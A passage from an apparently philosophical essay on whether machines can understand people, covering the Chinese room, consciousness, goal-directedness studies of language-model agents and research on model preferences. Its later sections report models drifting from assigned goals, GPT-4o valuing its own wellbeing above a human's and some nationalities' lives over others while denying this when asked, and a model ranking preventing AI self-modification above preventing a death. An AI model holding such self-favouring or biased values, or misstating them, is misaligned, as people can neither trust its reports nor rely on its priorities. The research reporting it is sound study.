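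In the memorising step, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that nothing in him understands it, because a part can have an ability that the whole lacks. A committee doesn't speak Chinese just because one of its members does. Searle's claim about the subsystem would prove that nothing in the man understands, but his opponents dispute that claim. He accuses them of insisting without argument that the system understands, though they can fairly make the same accusation about his denial. His stomach example is less troubling, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story.

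In the *robot reply*, the computer has a body, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle first points out that adding these causal links to the world concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Sloman, who thought that referring to outside things requires some causal link to them, could answer that the link belongs to the robot and not to the man inside. The argument then returns to whether the man's ignorance settles what the larger system understands.

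Another reply supposes that the program copies the pattern of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, much as the machine that calculated the clerk's answers simulated every particle in his body. Searle imagines a man who produces the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the pipes copy only the form of what the brain does and not its power to produce thoughts. Some simulations do produce the real thing, since a simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down. The disagreement is over whether understanding is more like adding or more like burning, and the water pipe example doesn't settle it.

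Searle briefly dismisses Turing's point that we know about other people's minds only from their behaviour. He says the question is what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that we would be right to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we should withdraw the attribution if we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

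He argues only against the idea that a program could by itself be sufficient for understanding. In his view, human beings are machines that understand, and an artificial machine might too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. Whether anything else has those powers is an empirical question.

### From meaning to consciousness

Searle's conclusion is about intentionality, and extending it to consciousness takes a further step. But the argument persuades us partly by appealing to consciousness. We are sure that the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese because he can tell from his own point of view that he doesn't. The system as a whole has no such point of view, or none that we can share. If someone asked the system in Chinese whether it understood, it would have to say yes, as a native speaker would.

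In a 2022 article, *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, Robert Pepperell argued that human understanding involves consciousness, and that this may partly explain why people did better than machines at some tasks. He suggested that engineers who want machines with humanlike understanding should model the natural processes closely. His argument from performance is weaker now, because machines have improved enormously at tasks that people once did better. Unless the machines became conscious as they improved, a lack of consciousness was not what had held them back on those tasks.

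It is also unclear whether every act of human understanding is conscious. Grimm notes that highly developed skills become automatic, and we use them without awareness. A clerk with thirty years at the desk may add the platform number to his reply while thinking about his lunch. He is conscious, but his consciousness doesn't seem to produce that reply.

Some philosophers argue more specifically that nobody can acquire the concept of chronic pain or romantic love without having experienced it. Others claim only that people without the experience grasp the concept poorly. In an example from Stephen Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word, but she will probably apply it unreliably. This weaker claim can be tested. If a machine applied the word "love" to people's situations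 as reliably as their friends did, the objection about unreliable use would no longer apply to it, and critics of the machine would have to say what else its grasp of the concept lacked.

### A counsellor who has never grieved

Imagine a young counsellor whose family and friends are all alive. A widower comes to see her six months after his wife's death. He still puts out two cups every morning. His daughter wants to clear her mother's wardrobe, and he wants to stop her without starting a quarrel.

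Grimm distinguishes two senses of knowing what another person's life is like. The first is knowing how an experience feels, as we know the taste of vanilla. The second concerns attitudes, and requires being able to imagine caring about things as the other person does. Grimm considers the second more fundamental to understanding people. The counsellor hasn't shared the widower's experience and doesn't know how grief feels, but she is well placed to have the second kind of knowledge. She loves people and has kept old letters, so she shares his concerns and can see why the clothes matter to him.

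Alonso proposes in *Understanding Other Conscious Minds* that people may think about others' experiences partly by theorising and partly by simulating them. The counsellor has less experience to draw on for simulation than someone who has been bereaved. She might expect the widower to improve a little every week, and be surprised when he breaks down at a song on the radio in the eighth month. She might not guess that he is also relieved, after nursing his wife for years, and ashamed of his relief. But she can learn about such reactions from clients and colleagues, and may then make no more mistakes than a widowed counsellor, possibly fewer. The widowed counsellor knows how one bereavement felt, and if she felt no relief herself, she may be slow to notice his.

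We can test the two claims separately by replacing the counsellor, first with Grimm's visitor and then with a machine. The visitor, if it is conscious but has never been attached to anyone, might treat the wardrobe as we treat the saucers of mud. It could predict that the widower will refuse to have it cleared, but it wouldn't see that keeping one coat might be enough. A machine with no experiences might see this at once, if it had learned what people hold on to after a death and why. For the problem with the daughter, the machine would understand him better than the visitor does, because it grasps human concerns and consciousness is little use here without that grasp.

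For some other purposes, accuracy may not be enough. The philosopher Olivia Bailey describes *humane understanding*, a direct appreciation of how someone's emotions make sense, which we get only by imagining their situation with feeling. She argues that people need this understanding from others for its own sake. The young counsellor can understand the widower in this way because she has emotions to imagine with, even though she has never grieved, but a machine that feels nothing can't, however well it predicts what he will say or want next. If Bailey is right about what people need, that is a real loss to him, though it doesn't affect the advice about the coat.

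The widower may also want a listener to speak from their own experience of loss, which is easy to mistake for understanding. If he asks whether it ever gets easier, the widowed counsellor can answer, "It did for me." Neither the young counsellor nor the machine can truthfully say that; they can only report what other people have said.

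## Whether present AI systems regulate their own pursuit of goals

There is no agreed test for whether a machine shares human concerns or feels anything, but researchers can test whether it adjusts its own actions to keep pursuing a goal. This ability, *self-regulating purposiveness*, is the first of the three conditions, and the clerk showed it when he called the traveller back from platform 1. It is not enough for understanding a person, but helping someone usually takes several steps, and a machine that can't stay with a task soon stops acting on whatever it has grasped about them.

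### Persistence, plasticity and sensitivity to consequences

A system shows *persistence* if it keeps pursuing a goal after a disturbance, as when the clerk answers a ringing phone and then finishes giving directions. It shows *plasticity* if it can reach the goal by different routes, as when the footbridge is closed and the clerk sends the traveller through the underpass. It shows *sensitivity to consequences* if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the wires to the announcement buttons for platforms 3 and 7 have been crossed. Once the clerk learns this, he presses the button marked 3 to reach people on platform 7.

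*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse lands where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

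0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will head left. If it still heads right, it was probably following a habit.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that a thermostat is an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent together, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. They treat most trained programs the same way, because a program whose settings no longer change can't adapt to a new environment without retraining. Butlin also excludes the thermostat, but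 his reason is that it never learned anything. On his account, even a robot that moves efficiently through a maze is not an agent if somebody programmed the route.

Language models are an awkward case for Kenton and colleagues' account of agency. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, but if it is told that the wires to two buttons have been swapped, it can choose the other button in its next reply. Researchers can therefore test whether a model is sensitive to the consequences of its actions by telling it that those consequences have changed.

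### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system maximises a given *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome.

1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
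2. For each level of success the system could have, find the behaviour that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Pick the level that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess, measuring accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to each action.

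Suppose a machine at the station directs each traveller left or right, and the correct platform is equally often on either side. If it chooses the correct side with probability p, its score is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − ln 0.5

A machine that is right 90% of the time scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A machine that chooses at random scores 0, and one that is always right scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19.

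A thermostat also has two options, on and off. If the room is too cold as often as it is too warm, and the thermostat always makes the correct choice, it scores 0.69, which is higher than the score of the machine that sends one traveller in ten the wrong way. The calculation ignores whether warmth matters to the thermostat, so the measure doesn't detect whether a system has purposes of its own. It also doesn't detect sensitivity to consequences, since the thermostat gets the top score in an ordinary house but would still fail with the altered heater. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only conditions in which someone has observed the system, and suggest that changing those conditions could separate true goals from spurious ones.

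The score also depends heavily on which goal we test. Any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The template that adds a platform number to every departure time would score perfectly for printing platform numbers. We would have to record who boards to find out whether it is directed at getting people onto trains. A machine that always sent travellers to the wrong side would also score 0.69, because we could predict its behaviour from their destination just as well.

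### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A clerk with poor eyesight may send people to the wrong platform however hard he tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

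In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 18 centimetres but actually averages 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues gave each model parts of a task separately, such as measuring one block or carrying out a finished plan. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks:

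- Find the two tallest blocks, using measurements that contain random errors.
- Work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- Build those two towers while the environment replaces about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both scored very high on building towers despite the disturbances. They made mistakes, but did about as well as their abilities allowed. The clearest failures were in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but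 then measured each one only once.

A long conversation can make a model less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the parts of a task within one equally long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

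Another test measured persistence more directly. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but it collapsed when it reached a certain height, and they could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, those that were more goal-directed in other tests were more likely to rebuild.

A low score might mean that a model was pursuing something besides the goal in its instructions, not that it lacked purpose. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

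### Staying on course for longer

These models are now several generations old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in a simulated hedge fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but they also received news and messages from stakeholders urging them to reduce emissions instead. Drift was scored from 0, with all the money in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that didn't. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or very near zero for 30 rounds.

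The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some others seemed to recognise the goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related experiment where the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks they should have sold.

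A model that keeps the old stocks has failed to correct a deviation, but it may still have detected it. The clerk would fail in the same way if he realised he had sent the traveller to platform 1 and gave the next person the right platform, but never called the traveller back. Some of the drift may have come from unclear instructions, though, since GPT-5-mini did poorly until Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that stocks it already held counted towards the goal.

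*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents, meaning language models together with software that lets them take actions, keep working until they have done a required amount. The agents searched real software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that fitted a description, and a separate program checked each item. The study compared three kinds of controlling software. The basic kind only carried out the model's actions. The second also prevented the model from stopping early. The third recorded what the model had already submitted, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new results. The success rates over 36 tasks were as follows.

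| Model | Basic software | No early stopping | Progress record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |

With the basic software, 88% of GPT-4.1-mini's submissions were duplicates. The progress record eliminated them. Preventing the models from giving up helped much less, because they could still use their remaining steps to repeat work. Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both completed many of the 50-item tasks but only 3 of the 9 tasks with 100 items, and adding a checklist to the instructions didn't improve this. Newer models may manage 100 items easily, but an agent can do every step competently and still lose track of its progress.

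### Looking inside an agent on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with evidence from inside a network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right.

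When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, which is good evidence of plasticity. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The goal in its instructions explains most of its behaviour, but not these detours. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

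The researchers then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the network's activity before the model began reasoning about its move. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of their true positions. This produced an approximate map of how the model might represent the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on this map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with poor information. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible directions.

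Interventions gave weaker support. Changing the network's activity altered the model's moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once, and only at the words that described the grid or just before the move. Changes to single layers had no effect at the kind of position where the probe had read the map. The information is present there, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses it from there. A model could also represent where the goal is without aiming to reach it. A plan would be the best evidence of an aim, but the plans the probes recovered were mostly immediate. The probes predicted the next move 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but got the first five moves right in only 7% of cases.

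### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested a kind of sensitivity to consequences that matters for whether models have purposes of their own. People often work harder to bring about outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices were so consistent that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest.

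The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. Other language models, which did not see the promises, judged work written for an outcome the model had ranked high against work written for one it had ranked low. They preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

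When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best, as a conscientious translator might whoever benefits. Some promises did affect their work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no outcome. The models may have weighed the harm, or the harmful words may have triggered a trained reaction. Either way, a model's choice between two outcomes poorly predicted which outcomes it would work harder for.

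### Which system has the goal

A machine at the desk includes a network, instructions, a record of the conversation, and software that connects them to tools such as the departure board. The goal of getting the traveller onto her train might belong to one of these parts or to all of them together. If the goal concerns this particular traveller, it can't belong to the network alone, because the same network may be helping her reach Montreal and someone else reach Toronto, in two conversations that have no effect on each other.

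Cai and colleagues' results suggest that the ability to keep pursuing a goal can belong to the whole agent, including its software. Three models of different ability did about equally well with the progress record and far worse without it. The software kept the count and compared it with the target, as a thermostat compares the temperature with its setting. A person who keeps a tally on paper also relies on an external record, but we still say that the goal is hers, partly because she chose to keep the tally. Here the researchers supplied the record. If a model set up and consulted its own record, there would be more reason to credit it with regulating itself. GPT-5.4 also reached 72% with general-purpose memory software, which suggests that it can make good use of a record not designed for counting.

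Instructions also influence which goal a model pursues. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote the original instructions to demand lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Their own past actions, still on record, apparently influenced them more than the new instruction. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's working identity at any moment is whatever is in the text the model is processing. On this account, an instruction that has dropped out of that text no longer gives the agent a goal, even if a copy remains in storage.

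Some goals may belong to a character that training has produced. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the idea that a network is a simulator that can produce many characters, most of them too fleeting to count as minds. It argues that the helpful assistant is an exception, because developers design it to be stable and to have particular values and traits. If so, catching the 6:15 is only the assistant's current task, while being willing to help and averse to harm are lasting parts of its character. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, and Everitt and colleagues' finding that the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. However, neither study separated the character from other properties of the network.

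Chen and colleagues point out that a product may route different requests to different models, even if it looks like a single model. If one model answers the traveller's question and another deals with the cancelled train, only the product as a whole has pursued her goal throughout.

### What the four views would conclude

People who think sensible behaviour is enough can accept that present agents regulate their pursuit of many goals, to a degree that varies with the task. An agent that loses count while looking for 100 items can still have had the goal of finding them, just as a person can. Interpretationists attribute the goal to whichever system's behaviour it best explains, often the whole agent. Zhou and Ackerman's result is harder to accommodate, because treating a model's ranking of outcomes as a set of desires gave wrong predictions about how well the model would work.

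People who require the right inner workings will want to know what keeps the agent pursuing its goal. Arghal and colleagues partly answer this for one small model on a simple task. People who hold this view should treat the claim that the network represents its goal as plausible but unproven until interventions on a particular internal state change the model's behaviour as predicted. They could say more confidently that Cai and colleagues' improved agents regulate themselves, since we know exactly how the progress record works, but that conclusion applies to the agent, not the network.

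For those who hold that a machine must have purposes of its own, high scores are weak evidence, since a thermostat gets them too. Most of these agents would meet the 1943 definition of purpose, but an enactivist will reply that none of them had anything to lose. Zhou and Ackerman came closer to testing for such purposes, and they found no sign that the models worked for what they preferred. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, propose a weaker requirement, that a system recognise goals as its own. Their program starts with no notion of a goal, observes its own behaviour, and infers what it could be trying to achieve. It can then work out which events help or hinder that goal. The researchers call the resulting concerns "cold" because they involve information without feeling. Someone who sides with Jonas will say that inferring a goal from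 one's own behaviour isn't the same as caring about it.

For those who think understanding a person requires human concerns or experience, persistence in a goal may even count against a machine. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the instructions were to put insured patients first, and treating the sickest first counted as drift. A nurse who abandoned those instructions because patients were dying would score badly on this test, but she might understand her patients better than a nurse who followed the instructions.

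## How alike the goals of machine and person must be

An agent can stick to a task for hours while pursuing a goal that no person would want. One proposed condition for the machine at the station is that its goals have a structure comparable to ours. "Comparable" could mean at least three things.

- *The same goals.* The machine wants what the person wants.
- *The same organisation.* The machine may want different things, but its goals are related as ours are, so it gives up a small one for a large one about when a person would.
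- *Enough overlap.* The machine has enough in common with people to describe their goals correctly, whatever its own are like.

Understanding a person doesn't require having the same goals. The human clerk understands the traveller without wanting to go to Montreal himself. He may come to want her to catch her train, but only because he has understood that she wants to, so this shared wish can't be what made the understanding possible. People also understand those whose goals oppose their own, as when a ticket inspector guesses where a fare dodger will hide.

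It is harder to dismiss the idea that the clerk's goals must be organised like the traveller's. He knows without asking that she would give up a coffee to catch the train, and he may know it because he would do the same.

### What interpretation takes for granted

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that nobody can interpret another person without finding a good deal of agreement with them.

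1. Imagine an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes. The interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances.
2. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what it means to them and also on what they believe. The interpreter can't work out either without the other.
3. The interpreter therefore has to assume something about the speaker's beliefs, namely that they are mostly true and mostly consistent. The only standard available for judging this is the interpreter's own.
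4. What makes a belief a belief about trains is its connection with many other beliefs, such as that trains run on rails and carry people. Someone who got all of these wrong would not have false beliefs about trains, but beliefs about something else, or none.
5. So we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of shared belief.

Davidson called the assumption in step 3 the *principle of charity*, though he considered it unavoidable rather than kind. In his best-known example, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the handsome "yawl". Both are two-masted sailing boats. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch and hasn't mistaken the boat. The clerk reasons the same way when a man with a rail ticket to Montreal asks what time the tram goes, and concludes that the man probably means the train.

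In later essays Davidson extended the argument to desires. If an interpretation implies that a traveller ran to the platform because she wanted above all to miss her train, we suspect that the interpretation is wrong before we suspect that her desires are so strange.

The argument supports the requirement that the goals of machine and person overlap enough, and a weak version of the requirement that those goals be organised in the same way. An interpreter has to expect that people take steps towards what they want, and that someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking will also prefer the train to walking. The interpreter does not have to share the person's preferences.

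Even the assumption that people's beliefs are true needs adjusting. If the train has moved to platform 3 and the traveller hurries to platform 7, the clerk does better to assume she is mistaken. Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, proposed that we should attribute to people the beliefs and errors that would be natural in their position. A machine can follow that principle if it knows what is natural for people, even if the same things would not be natural for the machine. Davidson's interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker and has to rely on the interpreter's own standards, whereas a language model has already learned from what people write about one another.

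### Machines with goals independent of ours

Riegler's *The paradox of autonomy* distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A robotic lawnmower finds only the steps towards a goal its designers chose, while living things and, he expects, future machines develop goals of their own. Engineers want to give household robots more autonomy because people are too unpredictable for a fixed list of instructions. But an instruction to a fully autonomous system would only trigger a change in it, and the system's own organisation would determine what that change was. Riegler argues that such machines' goals could eventually become so independent of ours that we could no longer interact with them.

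He also thinks we would have trouble finding out what those goals were. He imagines a closed box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs, and calculates that someone could wire it in

4¹⁶ = 2³² ≈ 4 billion

ways. Observers faced with this many possibilities simplify, he says, by projecting themselves into the machine. The number is less discouraging than it looks, because a single observation can rule out a great many wirings at once.

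Riegler himself offers horses as a partial counterexample, since people learned to work with them even though horses have their own goals. But he notes that people domesticated only 14 of 148 mammal species, because the animals had to meet several conditions, such as not panicking easily and living in hierarchies that a human could enter and lead. Machines share no ancestry with us and might meet none of these conditions.

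Riegler is mainly concerned with whether people could instruct machines, but obedience is a poor guide to understanding. He does not count cats as domesticated, because they don't obey commands, yet a cat and its owner may understand each other well when the cat wants food. A swindler who sells a traveller a forged ticket has goals opposed to hers, and he succeeds only if he understands what she wants and what she will believe. Independent goals therefore threaten trust and control more than they threaten understanding.

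### When people differ from one another

People differ in what they notice, enjoy and find tiring, so we can ask whether they understand others better when they are alike. Psychologists have often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, objects that non-autistic people are also often wildly wrong about what autistic people think and want. He calls this the *double empathy problem*, a breakdown between two people with different outlooks that can't be attributed to either one alone. Autistic people experience this breakdown every day, while non-autistic people find it unusual.

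Milton adds that many autistic people may understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, because they have to get by in that society. If so, need and practice can partly make up for being different.

In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested the idea by having each person in a chain of eight retell a story to the next, as Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) recount in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*. Chains of autistic people preserved the story as well as chains of non-autistic people, but chains that alternated between the two lost significantly more of it.

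Crompton's team repeated the experiment with a larger and more varied sample. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* reports 311 participants. According to Salvesen Mindroom's *Communication between autistic and non-autistic people* (2024), the team recruited 54 groups of six in Scotland, England and the United States. Everyone was autistic in 18 groups, nobody was in another 18, and the remaining 18 were evenly mixed. The researchers told the first person in each group a story, which each person retold to the next, and counted how many details survived each retelling. This time the mixed groups did as well as the others. People still reported better rapport with those of their own kind, so likeness affected how the exchange felt more than how much information they passed on. The team suspects that the first result depended on a narrower sample,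 since differences of age, nationality and gender also affect how people share information.

Wilks and colleagues found the same pattern with 310 adults and a task that depended less on words. Each person showed the next how to twist a puzzle of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. The researchers had predicted that mixed chains would do worse, but those chains did not.

These experiments count against the claim that unlike people can't communicate, but they provide little evidence about goals. A person can retell a story, or copy a dog, without knowing what the other person wants. A study by Shannon Cahalan and colleagues, published in June 2026, came closer to testing goals by having people learn one another's likes and dislikes. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes how autistic adolescents, non-autistic adolescents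 and non-autistic adults first rated 120 foods and activities, such as sushi and roller skates. Then 191 non-autistic adults and 202 autistic adolescents guessed a particular teenager's ratings one at a time, seeing the true answer after each guess. Nobody told them whether the teenager was autistic.

Autistic adolescents, like the adults, predicted the tastes of non-autistic teenagers better than those of autistic ones, which suggests that likeness was not what mattered. Autistic teenagers' tastes varied more from one to the next, so each was harder to predict.

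The study's own accounts of this result conflict. George Washington University's *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026) presents it as new evidence for the double empathy problem, whereas the abstract of an earlier version, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, says that it contradicts the theory on social learning. The abstract is more convincing, since the theory predicts an advantage within each group and the autistic adolescents had none. But the study measured tastes, and two autistic teenagers can have very different ones. The result therefore shows that belonging to the same group doesn't help much, but leaves open whether having the same tastes would. The study also didn't have non-autistic adolescents make guesses, so differences between its two groups of guessers could be due to age.

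The double empathy theory is hard to assess partly because it can mean several things. *The double empathy problem* (2024), a critique by Livingston and colleagues, argues that researchers have conceptualised the theory poorly and confuse it with other ideas, though *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* replies in support of the theory. Tests in which people infer one another's thoughts from video have not settled the matter. So far, the evidence from humans gives little support to the view that understanding someone requires goals organised like theirs.

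### Whether models have an ordering of goals to compare

Before asking whether a machine's goals are organised like ours, we need to know whether they are organised at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one of each pair. They then looked for a utility function that would fit the choices. Since a model may choose differently on different occasions, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

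Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If x is one unit better than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Some of the structure also looked human. Larger models tended to value a situation according to where it was likely to lead, as the traveller values knowing the platform number. They also discounted future money as people tend to, along a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose $1,000 in ten months is worth $500 to someone today. If the value keeps halving every ten months, $1,000 in 60 months is worth 1,000 / 2⁶, or about $16.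 On a hyperbolic curve it is worth 1,000 / (1 + 60/10), or about $143.

A machine's preferences can be orderly without being like ours. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright.

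Later studies cast doubt on how much these choices reveal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended, and they did so for between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences. Forcing a choice may therefore create a ranking where a model has none. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to surveys about values shifted significantly when only the layout of the options or the form of the reply changed.

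Mazeika and colleagues had found their own results stable under rewording, but Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task during which models made their choices. Five models chose between outcomes with no stated purpose, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, so saving a life stayed above receiving money and receiving money stayed above debt. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which the model would exchange one for the other was about two and a half times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, but for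 none in the news article.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. The difference matters here because a model that chooses what a video blogger would choose may be adapting to a person's goals, which is closer to understanding that person than keeping its own ranking would be.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence in another way. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one. The table gives, for six models, the share of comparisons that met this standard at every step, with and without time to reason first.

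| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the middle one, which goes against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning helped most of these models, especially the small ones. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The failures therefore came from not applying that ranking to other choices, rather than from confusion about which version was better.

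The test is strict, since one dip in seven steps counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. More importantly, Ajayi and colleagues compared the models with a perfectly consistent chooser, whereas people's choices also vary with how the options are framed. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't make a machine's preferences unlike ours. To judge that, we would need to know whether people are inconsistent in the same places.

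It is also unclear whether these rankings are goals. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work that found substantial gaps between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings hardly predicted what the models would work harder for. Current models seem to share our broad priorities, but there is little sign yet that they have a stable, detailed ordering that could be compared with a person's.

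### A model that predicts people's choices

A machine might describe our goals well without having an ordering like ours, and the model Centaur illustrates that possibility. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Given a written description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next one. For people outside its training data, it predicted choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for such experiments, and it still did well when the story around a task changed.

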